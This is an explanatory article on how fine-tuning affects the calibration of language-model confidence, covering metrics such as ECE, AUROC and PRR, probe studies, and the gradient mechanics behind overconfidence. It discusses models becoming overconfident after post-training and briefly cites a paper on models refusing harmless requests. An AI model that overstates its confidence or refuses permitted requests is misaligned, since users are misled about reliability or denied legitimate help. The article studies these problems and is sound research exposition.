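# Preserving calibrated uncertainty in language models during fine-tuning

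## What is calibrated uncertainty in a language model, and how is it measured?

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the preceding text. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that it follows instructions or handles a speciality such as medicine or law. A pretrained model's probabilities are a useful guide to which of its answers are likely to be right, but fine-tuning can make them less reliable. For example, a wrong answer that had 40% probability before fine-tuning may have 95% afterwards. Researchers have proposed several ways to fine-tune a model without this damage, and judging them requires defining carefully what they should preserve.

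Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Papers often discuss it alongside abstention (declining to answer, or saying "I don't know") and the retention of old skills, but a model can have one of these without the others. It may decline half of all questions and still be very overconfident on the ones it answers. It may also keep its full score on a history exam even though its probabilities no longer distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

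### Token probabilities and two kinds of uncertainty

After the words "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.97 and scatter the remainder over thousands of other tokens. Token entropy measures how widely the probability spreads:

H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all possible next tokens.

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. Two tokens at 0.5 each give one bit, and eight tokens at 0.125 each give three.

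High entropy can have different causes. A model asked where an obscure nineteenth-century botanist was born may split its probability between two towns. This uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge, and a model trained on the right parish register would not have it. In the sentence "The concert ... at eight", "began" and "started" fit equally well. That uncertainty is aleatoric, since no further knowledge would settle which word a writer will choose. The entropy may be exactly one bit in both cases, so a training procedure cannot use entropy alone to distinguish a missing fact from a choice of phrasing.

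### Calibration and expected calibration error

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level c, a fraction c of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. Researchers usually check this with a calibration plot, which groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) gives an example from multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. For its predecessor GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

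Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces such a plot to one number:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|, summed over the groups.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the 0.9 group is 45/60 = 0.75, a gap of 0.15. Accuracy in the 0.6 group is 24/40 = 0.6, so the gap is zero. The ECE is (60/100) × 0.15 + (40/100) × 0 = 0.09. Because the formula takes absolute values, the ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident, as this one is, or underconfident.

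ECE also depends on how predictions are grouped. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, whereas *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) used a smoothed variant called SmoothECE, so figures from different papers are not strictly comparable. Calibration also varies with the questions, and a model that is well calibrated on trivia may be poorly calibrated on contract law.

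### Discrimination

A user deciding which answers to double-check needs confidence scores with good discrimination, meaning that right answers tend to receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Low ECE does not guarantee this. The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

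The example above has 69 right answers and 31 wrong ones, which make 2,139 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 pairs and ties in 1,059, so the AUROC is about 0.58. The table compares that model with two others that give the same 100 answers but with different confidence levels. It includes the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better.

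| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.222 |
| 0.75 for the same 60, 0.6 for the same 40 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.209 |
| 0.69 for all 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.214 |

The bottom row has a perfect ECE but no discrimination, because every answer has the average accuracy as its confidence. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a model that assigns 25% to each of four options whatever the question. It is right a quarter of the time, so its ECE is zero, but nobody would want to use it. In the middle row, lowering 0.9 to 0.75 fully repairs the calibration without changing the ranking, so a later correction can fix this kind of damage. Rescaling cannot restore the ranking when a model has the same confidence in every answer.

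AUROC needs answers that are plainly right or wrong. For translations and summaries, whose quality comes in degrees, many papers use the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, one discards outputs starting with the least confident and tracks the average quality of what remains. One then compares the area under that curve with the areas that random discarding and an ideal ordering (the "oracle") would produce:

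PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random).

A PRR of 1 means ideal ordering, and 0 means ordering no better than chance. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) calls negative values "perverse", because the model is then more uncertain about its good outputs than its bad ones. Some papers, including *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025), stop the curve once half the outputs have been rejected, on the ground that rejecting more would be impractical in most real applications.

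PRR measures how well confidence scores discriminate, not how well calibrated they are. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a model could halve every confidence it gives and keep the same PRR. *ReDAct* (2026), a paper on when an AI agent should defer, accurately uses PRR for "discriminative quality", but *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, uses it as its measure of "calibration".

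### Where the uncertainty can be read

All these measures need a confidence score to work on, and there are at least four places to get one.

**Token probabilities** are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. On a multiple-choice question with options A, B, C and D, the confidence in each option is the probability of its letter divided by the total for all four letters. Open questions are harder because the probability of a single answer is split among several strings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

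**Agreement between samples** avoids that problem. An evaluator asks the model the same question many times, groups the responses by meaning, and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of 50 responses amount to "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. This requires 50 responses instead of one, and a reliable way to decide which responses mean the same thing.

**Internal activations**, the numbers passed between the layers of the network, may carry information that never reaches the output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations to predict whether the model's answer is right, usually with the model itself frozen. Kadavath and colleagues used a similar method. They sampled thirty answers to each trivia question, recorded how many were right, and trained an extra output to predict that share from the question alone. They fine-tuned the whole model together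 with the extra output, so the result shows more about what a model can learn about its own knowledge than about what its activations already contained. The AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a task of completing passages from stories, and the latter rose to 0.853 once the training data included that task. A classifier of this kind can therefore fail on unfamiliar material even when the model has the relevant information.

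**The model's own words** ("I am about 80% sure") are the only measure of its confidence that an ordinary user sees. The model generates them like any other text, and its architecture does not force the stated number to match the underlying probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that for models fine-tuned on human feedback, the stated number was often better calibrated than those probabilities.

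Some methods are hybrids. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability the model assigned to the "true" option. They called this P(True). It is a token probability, but it concerns whether the answer is correct rather than how it is phrased.

A training method may keep one of these readings calibrated but not another. *Confident in a Confidence Score* reports that fine-tuning on example responses tended to make probability-based scores overconfident and agreement-based scores underconfident. A claim that a method "preserves uncertainty" is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which reading was tested.

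### How developers fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses. At each position, the loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave the example's next token. Training therefore raises that token's probability and, since probabilities sum to one, lowers the total probability of the alternatives.

In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, trains on these pairs without a separate model to score responses.

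In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is also a form of preference training, the score comes from a reward model that developers have trained on human comparisons of responses. For mathematics or code, the score can come from an automatic check of the answer.

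Low-rank adapters (LoRA) limit what training changes, and developers can combine them with any of the methods above. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small correction to each chosen weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of almost 17 million.

A KL penalty discourages the tuned model from drifting away from the base model, which is the model before fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), is zero when two distributions p and q are the same and grows as they become more different. Developers compute it between the two models' next-token distributions, multiply it by a chosen coefficient and add it to the loss.

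### How well calibrated pretrained models are

Early evidence that pretrained models can be well calibrated came from multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on large sets of these questions. When the prompt displayed the options with letters, the largest models were well calibrated, even on a test built around common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few worked examples, but it was sensitive to format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

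OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the finding widely known. It plots GPT-4's calibration on the same questions from a multiple-choice test called MMLU before and after post-training, the fine-tuning that turned GPT-4 into an assistant. The pretrained model's plot lies close to the diagonal of perfect calibration, with an ECE of 0.007, but after post-training the plot departs markedly from the diagonal and the ECE is 0.074. These results are for one model on part of one test.

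Nakkiran and colleagues extended the result to open-ended questions in 2025. They tested models from four families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They sampled fifty responses to each question and measured confidence as the share that gave the most common answer. Across more than 650 experiments, pretrained models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were nearly all well calibrated. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones. This appears to conflict with the earlier finding that calibration improves with size, but the two studies used different question formats and measured confidence differently.

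They also offer an explanation. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where 70% of its responses agree. Shifting some probability away from the majority answer on those questions would lower the model's average loss on the correct text. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. They then assume, plausibly but without full proof, that pretraining makes all such adjustments that are easy. An adjustment is easy only if the network can predict, before it produces the first token, how its answers will be distributed. To test this, they trained rank-8 LoRA adapters to predict a model's own spread of answers from the question alone. The models whose adapters predicted this well were also better calibrated.

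The same reasoning implies that a model will be poorly calibrated when it must reason through several steps to reach an answer. Pretrained models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were indeed underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of the models' answers agreed on it.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports that current models are uncalibrated "even in simple settings" that involve numbers. The evidence that models are well calibrated before fine-tuning is strongest for short factual answers and lettered multiple-choice questions. Researchers have also used these formats most often to measure how fine-tuning affects calibration.

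## How much uncertainty information does fine-tuning destroy?

Fine-tuning can make a model overconfident without making its confidence less informative, for example by inflating its confidence scores but preserving how they rank its answers. In worse cases, the ranking also becomes less accurate. When a model's output probabilities no longer separate its right answers from its wrong ones, the uncertainty is unexpressed if its internal activations still separate them, and erased if they no longer do.

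The invented figures in the table show how measurements could distinguish these outcomes. The last column gives the AUROC of a probe trained from scratch on each model's activations.

| Model | ECE of outputs | AUROC of outputs | AUROC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| After, confidence only rescaled | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| After, uncertainty unexpressed | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
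| After, uncertainty erased | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The last three rows have the same ECE, so ECE alone cannot show how much information a model has lost. The rise in GPT-4's ECE during post-training is compatible with any of these three rows.

### Calibration error after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked the ECE of LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model from Meta, over three epochs (passes over the training data) of instruction tuning. They used equal-sized samples from Alpaca, a dataset generated by an OpenAI model, and OpenAssistant, a dataset written by volunteers. They tested the models on predicting ordinary text, on naming the people and things mentioned in Wikipedia sentences, and on MMLU.

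Calibration generally worsened with fine-tuning, and more so with further epochs. Training all the weights on Alpaca worsened it most. With LoRA adapters the deterioration was slight, and later epochs often changed the ECE by only about 0.001. Even in this early study, though, the model trained on OpenAssistant and the one trained on Alpaca with LoRA both had a lower ECE on MMLU after one epoch than the original LLaMA. A further round of RLHF did not significantly worsen calibration.

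In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) showed that the measured effect of tuning on calibration depends on the metric. They compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of models from six families on multiple-choice tests. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell after tuning in some cases, such as OLMo-7B on HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage) and Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions in MMLU. In the same cases, static calibration error (SCE), which takes account of the model's confidence in every option, rose or hardly changed.

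The results also depended on how they extracted confidence from the model. When they scored each option by the lowest-scoring token in its text, SCE fell by about 6% for Mistral 7B on two of the tests. When they used the probability of the option's letter, SCE rose for every model on every test. They consider the letter-based method the strictest, because letters do not overlap as "2.2x10¹¹ kg" and "2.2x10¹⁴ kg" do. That is a fair reason to prefer it for lettered questions, but it isn't evidence about free-text answers.

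More recent models show the same pattern on lettered questions, often with larger increases. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested open models from Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen) and Google (Gemma) on MMLU. They also separated the effect of training from that of the chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns. The table gives the ECE, calculated over all four options.

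| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, instruction tuning added 0.131 to the ECE and the chat template added a further 0.027. Calibration worsened on average even though accuracy rose in every case. The effect varies widely between developers. In ordinary chat use, Gemma 3 4B has an ECE almost four times that of Llama 3.1 70B. In each family, the smaller model also ended up worse calibrated than the larger one. "Instruction tuning" here means each developer's entire post-training, which usually includes preference training, so these figures do not isolate the effect of supervised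 fine-tuning.

### Overconfidence that a change of prompt can reduce

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model is more confident in an answer because it appears to be the model's own. They put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Putting the answer in the assistant's turn raised average confidence on MMLU by 16 percentage points when they measured P(True), by 18 when the model stated a percentage, and by 27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". It also raised the ECE by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2, a proprietary OpenAI model, but was smaller.

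Moving the answer to the user's turn changes no weights, so post-training cannot have erased any calibration that this restores. Some of the harm from post-training is therefore reversible, but how much seems to depend on the model. Before post-training, the ECE of P(True) was 0.027 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.021 for Gemma 3 4B. In the chat format, it was 0.113 for Llama and 0.655 for Gemma. The reported improvements from moving the answer would bring Llama back to about 0.02 but leave Gemma at about 0.40.

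However, lower ECE does not show that the models recovered any discrimination. The four options are mutually exclusive, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total was between 198% and 315% with answers in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% with answers in the user's turn. When confidence is this inflated, lowering it for every answer reduces the ECE even if the ranking of right and wrong answers stays the same. An AUROC for each version of the prompt would show whether the change also improves that ranking.

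### Ranking across 216 combinations

*Confident in a Confidence Score* provides the broadest test of ranking. The study fine-tuned six models, from the small BART and Flan-T5 to Qwen 2.5 14B, on three tasks: translating English into Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). It applied twelve confidence scores to every model and task, 216 combinations in all, and repeated the training with three random seeds. Some scores used token probabilities, some measured agreement between outputs generated with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and some combined agreement with probability.

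The study uses "calibration" to mean PRR, so its results concern ranking, not ECE. After fine-tuning, PRR fell in 112 combinations (43 significantly) and rose in 104 (47 significantly). The paper concludes that fine-tuning changes PRR substantially, in a direction that is unpredictable from the original model.

This near-even split is probably misleading, because some scores, such as average token log probability, are high when a model is sure, while others, such as average token entropy, are high when it is unsure. In the paper's table of changes, such pairs have values of nearly equal size and opposite sign. For BART on SQuAD, the PRR change is +0.626 for token probability and −0.638 for token entropy, although both figures reflect the same improvement. Seven of the twelve scores behave like entropy in this table. The totals appear to count raw signs, and if so, almost any consistent effect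 of fine-tuning would produce a roughly even split. When the signs of those seven scores are reversed, about two-thirds of the changes are improvements, and most of the declines are on mathematics.

The sizes of the changes may also be unreliable. The table of changes lists a rise of 0.626 in BART's PRR on SQuAD, using token probability, but a separate table gives the PRR as 0.064 before fine-tuning and 0.345 after, a rise of 0.281, which is less than half as large.

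The choice of baseline also affects the result. Before fine-tuning, a model may continue the text of a question instead of answering it, and its confidence in such output means little. On GSM8K, several models had a PRR of exactly zero at this stage, which would happen if none of their answers were right, leaving nothing to rank. The study therefore also compared models after one epoch with the same models at the end of training. PRR fell in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two of the declines were significant. The count is similar to the earlier one and has the same problem of direction. Most of the significant changes are thus between a model that has not learned the task and one that has.

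Even so, anyone who relies on these scores has to recheck them as training goes on. For some combinations, PRR dropped by as much as 0.29 between consecutive epochs. The score that ranked outputs best could also change during training, as it did for Qwen 2.5 14B on translation. The number of training examples made a significant difference in 31 combinations, and still did in 13 with the number of training steps held fixed.

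The study tracked individual test items from the first epoch to the end of training. It classed an item as relatively overconfident if confidence rose while quality fell, and as relatively underconfident if confidence fell while quality rose. With token probability as the confidence score, overconfident changes outnumbered underconfident ones in 13 of 18 pairings of model and task. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, 51% of items became relatively overconfident and 12% relatively underconfident. The main exception was Flan-T5 on translation, where 80% of items became relatively underconfident. These labels describe the direction of a change, so a model could become relatively overconfident and still be underconfident overall.

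The study found the opposite tendency, towards underconfidence, when it measured confidence by agreement between outputs. This finding is less secure because the formula gives higher values when outputs disagree more, even though the paper labels the result as confidence. If the classification used those values without reversing them, it would count a model whose outputs had become more consistent as having lost confidence.

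In a final test, the study fine-tuned the models on questions about common misconceptions and used each score to pick out the right answers. AUROC fell in 35 of 72 cases. Many of the scores were close to chance before fine-tuning, so there was little information to lose. For example, the AUROC of token probability for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.532 to 0.465.

### Lower entropy is not the same as lost knowledge

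Fine-tuned models also spread their probability over fewer tokens. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. For each task they took 100 prompts and generated 100 responses to each. They added up the token entropy along every response, divided the average total by the average length, and converted the result into an effective number of choices per token:

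effective choices per token = exp(average total entropy / average length), with entropy in natural-log units.

A value of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The value fell in all twelve comparisons, with drops ranging from about 4% for Qwen on mathematics (from 1.23 to 1.17) to about 80% for Gemma on sentence completion (from 8.81 to 1.78).

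The total entropy of a response changed differently, because instruction-tuned models often write longer responses. For Gemma's stories, it rose by 29%, even though the effective number of choices per token fell by 72%. For Qwen's stories, it stayed about the same. A researcher could therefore report that tuning reduced or increased Gemma's uncertainty, depending on whether they measured it per token or per story.

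Neither figure measures how well a model's probabilities predict its errors. Suppose a pretrained model begins its solutions to algebra problems with "Let", "First", "We" or "The", and a tuned model always begins with "To solve this". Token entropy falls, but the only uncertainty lost is about phrasing, which is aleatoric. The tuned model's probabilities for the final answer may be just as spread out as before, and just as informative.

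Cheng and colleagues found some support for this reading. They compared token entropy with how much the responses to a prompt differed in meaning, which they measured with a separate text-embedding model. After controlling for length and task, the association was nearly three times as strong in the tuned models, so the entropy that remained after tuning more often accompanied differences in substance. Such differences would be a useful sign of epistemic uncertainty on factual questions, but Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the differences predicted errors, and they warn that entropy does not directly capture factuality.

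### Measurements on internal activations

Studies of activations address erasure more directly, and their results conflict. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and grouped them by training method. Some developers had used supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Others had used only one of the two.

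The models that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning or only reinforcement learning were poorly calibrated, meaning the probabilities of their outputs did not match how often they were right. Probes on their hidden states also showed that they had lost part of the uncertainty information. In models that had gone through both stages, probes predicted correctness more accurately than before. On this evidence, either stage alone can damage a model's internal uncertainty information as well as how the model expresses it.

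*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) reports the opposite effect for ordinary instruction tuning, which made correctness easier to predict from activations. Both results could be true, because training a model to imitate long chains of reasoning differs from training it to follow short instructions, even though both are supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The claim that SFT erases uncertainty therefore does not hold in general.

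Yao and colleagues' comparison between one and two stages of training doesn't isolate the training method, because they studied finished models from several developers that also differ in data, size and the developer's skill. The two-stage group includes DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, while the reinforcement-learning group includes smaller research models such as MiMo-7B-RL-Zero. The baselines in the accuracy tests differ too. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which had already undergone instruction tuning, but compared Qwen3-32B with itself, with reasoning switched off. The Qwen3-32B comparison therefore shows the effect of reasoning before an answer, not the effect of changing the weights.

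Accuracy changed too. The researchers used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. On TriviaQA, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answered 15.5% correctly, compared with 45.4% for the model it started from. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.2% to 47.2% after DeepSeek trained it on the output of a stronger reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.0%, slightly above DeepSeek-V3's 76.8%. A probe's task is different when the model gets far more questions wrong, even if the model's activations are equally informative.

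### What a probe can and cannot show

The change in accuracy matters because the simplest score for a probe, the share of answers it classifies correctly, depends on how many of the model's answers are wrong. A probe that labels every answer "wrong" would score 84.5% on MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's TriviaQA answers but only 54.6% on those of its starting model, even though it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones for either model. AUROC avoids this problem because such a probe would get 0.5 on both.

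A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information that predicts whether its answers are correct, but not that the model uses this information when it generates text. The information may not concern the model's own knowledge. Questions about obscure botanists are hard for most models, so a probe could do well by detecting the topic. Researchers can check for this by training a second classifier on the text of the questions alone. Only the probe's advantage over that classifier is evidence that the model represents something about its own reliability.

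A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. Suppose a probe trained on the original model reaches an AUROC of 0.84 but drops to 0.60 on the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning may have erased the signal or only changed how the network encodes it. Training a new probe on the fine-tuned model helps distinguish these possibilities. If the new probe reaches 0.84, the information is still there. If it reaches only about 0.60, erasure is more likely, though the signal might be in a layer the researchers did not examine or in a form too complex for a small probe to detect. Reasoning models make the signal harder to find, because evidence about an answer may appear at any of several thousand tokens before it.

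Fine-tuning also changes the model's answers, and so changes what a probe has to classify as right or wrong. A model that has learned the easy facts in a subject will make its remaining errors on harder questions, where right and wrong answers may be harder to separate. Researchers can control for this by giving both models the same set of right and wrong answers and training a probe on each model's activations as it processes them. A difference in AUROC then reflects what the models represent about the same material. The result would still apply only to answers that are already written, because a model's activations while it writes an answer may carry different information about whether that answer is a guess.

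## Why does fine-tuning make a model more confident than it should be?

Zhu and colleagues found that LLaMA's calibration generally worsened with instruction tuning, and worsened more with further passes over the data. The loss alone cannot explain this, because pretraining and SFT use the same one, the negative log probability of the next token. The average of this loss, called cross-entropy, is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies, so it should favour calibration at both stages. But fine-tuning differs from pretraining in how often the model sees each example and in who wrote the answers.

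### Why the loss should favour calibration

Suppose that questions of a certain kind have answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and that the model cannot tell which case it is facing. If it gives A a probability of q, its expected loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 0.76 at q = 0.9, with its minimum at q = 0.7. A loss whose expected value is best when the model predicts the true probabilities is called a proper scoring rule. In general, expected cross-entropy equals the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's, plus a constant, so it is lowest when the two distributions agree.

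Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use this argument to predict that SFT will produce well-calibrated confidence if the training data are representative of the task. They expect reinforcement learning to produce overconfidence. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward in the example is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1, so the best policy is to answer A every time with complete confidence. They argue that DPO has a similar effect, because its loss depends on how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the frequencies in the data don't limit that gap.

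To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven tasks using SFT, DPO and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For classification tasks, they used the probability of the model's chosen label as its confidence. For open questions, they used a version of P(True) with "Yes" and "No" as the options. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
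|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The SFT result supports the prediction. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, the second least confident tenth of answers originally had an average confidence of 1.00, but only 65% were right. After SFT, the corresponding tenth had an average confidence of 0.76, and 75% were right.

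The evidence about reinforcement learning is weaker, because ECE also fell under GRPO and DPO. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment cannot show how reinforcement learning affects a well-calibrated model. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Higher accuracy cannot fully explain the drop, since GRPO reduced ECE on TriviaQA from 0.255 to 0.191 while accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

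Nakkiran and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using three versions of Mistral 7B: the pretrained model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The comparison covers only one line of models. Their theory, like the scoring argument, predicts calibration only on data similar to the training data.

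Xie and colleagues also trained under conditions that favour calibration, and ordinary fine-tuning often has none of them. They made only about one and a half passes over 35,000 examples (1,600 steps of 32 examples). For mathematics and trivia, they trained the model on its own correct answers. They also included examples of the yes/no question they later used to measure confidence, labelled by whether the answer was correct.

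### What one training step does

Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a score z for each possible token, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

If the next token in the example is y, the loss is

L = −ln π_y = −z_y + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

∂L/∂zᵢ = πᵢ − 1 for the labelled token, and πᵢ for every other token.

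The gradient is thus the predicted probability minus the one-hot label, which is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for all others. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this gradient, which raises that token's logit and lowers the rest. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same single-token case to derive how one training step changes a model's logits.

Suppose a model is unsure which of three towns a botanist was born in, and the training example names the first. The table shows the effect of applying steps of size 1 directly to the logits. Real training changes the network's weights instead, so the step size varies, but it pushes the logits in the same direction.

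| | Before | Gradient at first step | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town (the label) | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Second town | 0.35 | +0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Third town | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Entropy, in nats (natural-log units) | 1.08 | | 0.92 | 0.62 |

The model becomes much more confident in an answer after seeing it asserted only once. If the answer is right, that confidence is useful for this question. But the training update doesn't depend on how good the evidence for the answer is, so it would be the same if the person who wrote the example had guessed.

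If the same question instead appeared many times, with the three towns as labels in 40%, 35% and 25% of cases, the average gradient for the first town would be 0.40 × (−0.60) + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0. The other two averages would also be zero, so the steps would cancel out and the model's uncertainty would stay the same. This is how a proper scoring rule preserves calibration, and it requires the training data to contain the real variety of answers.

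Unlikely targets have the most influence because, in this formula, the push on the labelled token's logit is 1 − π_y. The push is 0.05 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.95, and 0.99 if the probability was 0.01. An example that states an unknown fact can therefore push the logits about twenty times as hard as one that states a familiar fact. Unusual wording gets the same large push, even when the model knows the fact.

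### How fine-tuning data break the argument

A typical fine-tuning set has only one answer for each question, so the model reaches the lowest possible loss by giving every listed answer a probability of 1, even where another answer would have been equally good. Pretraining text also tends to show one continuation for each context, so single labels cannot fully explain the overconfidence.

Single labels do more harm when the model trains on them repeatedly. When a model sees a passage for the first time, its loss depends on how well it can generalise from other text, and unjustified confidence raises that loss. On later passes, the model can lower its loss by memorising the answer, and high confidence in a memorised answer does not raise the loss. In the table, the model learns nothing new about the botanist after the first step, but its confidence keeps rising. Developers often make several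 passes over a small fine-tuning set, which gives the model more opportunity to memorise it.

A different problem arises when the people who write the training answers are more accurate than the model. Suppose specialists use confident language in 95% of their answers because they know the subject. A model that correctly predicts how often they sound confident will also sound confident 95% of the time, even if only 60% of its answers are right. Its probability for the word "certainly" is well calibrated as a prediction of what a specialist would write, but users will read the word as a statement about how reliable the model's answer is, and in that sense it is miscalibrated. The problem may affect only the model's wording, since its probabilities for the possible answers could still be accurate.

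### How the lesson spreads to other questions

Learning a botanist's birthplace should not make a model more confident about the birthplace of a different botanist. Whether it does depends on how much the two questions share inside the network. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula from Ren and Sutherland for the effect of training on question x with answer y on the model's predictions for another question x′:

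change in log-probabilities for x′ ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y).

G is the gradient derived above, and η is the learning rate. K measures how much a weight change that alters the logits for x also alters those for x′. A converts the change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. If K is close to zero, training on x hardly affects x′. Two questions that differ only in a botanist's name are likely to have a large K.

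The model can reduce its loss on the botanist example in two ways. It can learn the fact, which should affect only questions about that botanist. It can also learn to name a single town confidently whenever a question has the form "Where was X born?", even when it doesn't know the answer. It may do some of both. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that after a model learns new facts, the answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts, which suggests that training on a fact often affects more questions than it should.

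### Training on facts the model does not know

John Schulman and others conjectured that training a model to state facts it does not know teaches it to make things up. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this conjecture in the best-known experiment on the problem.

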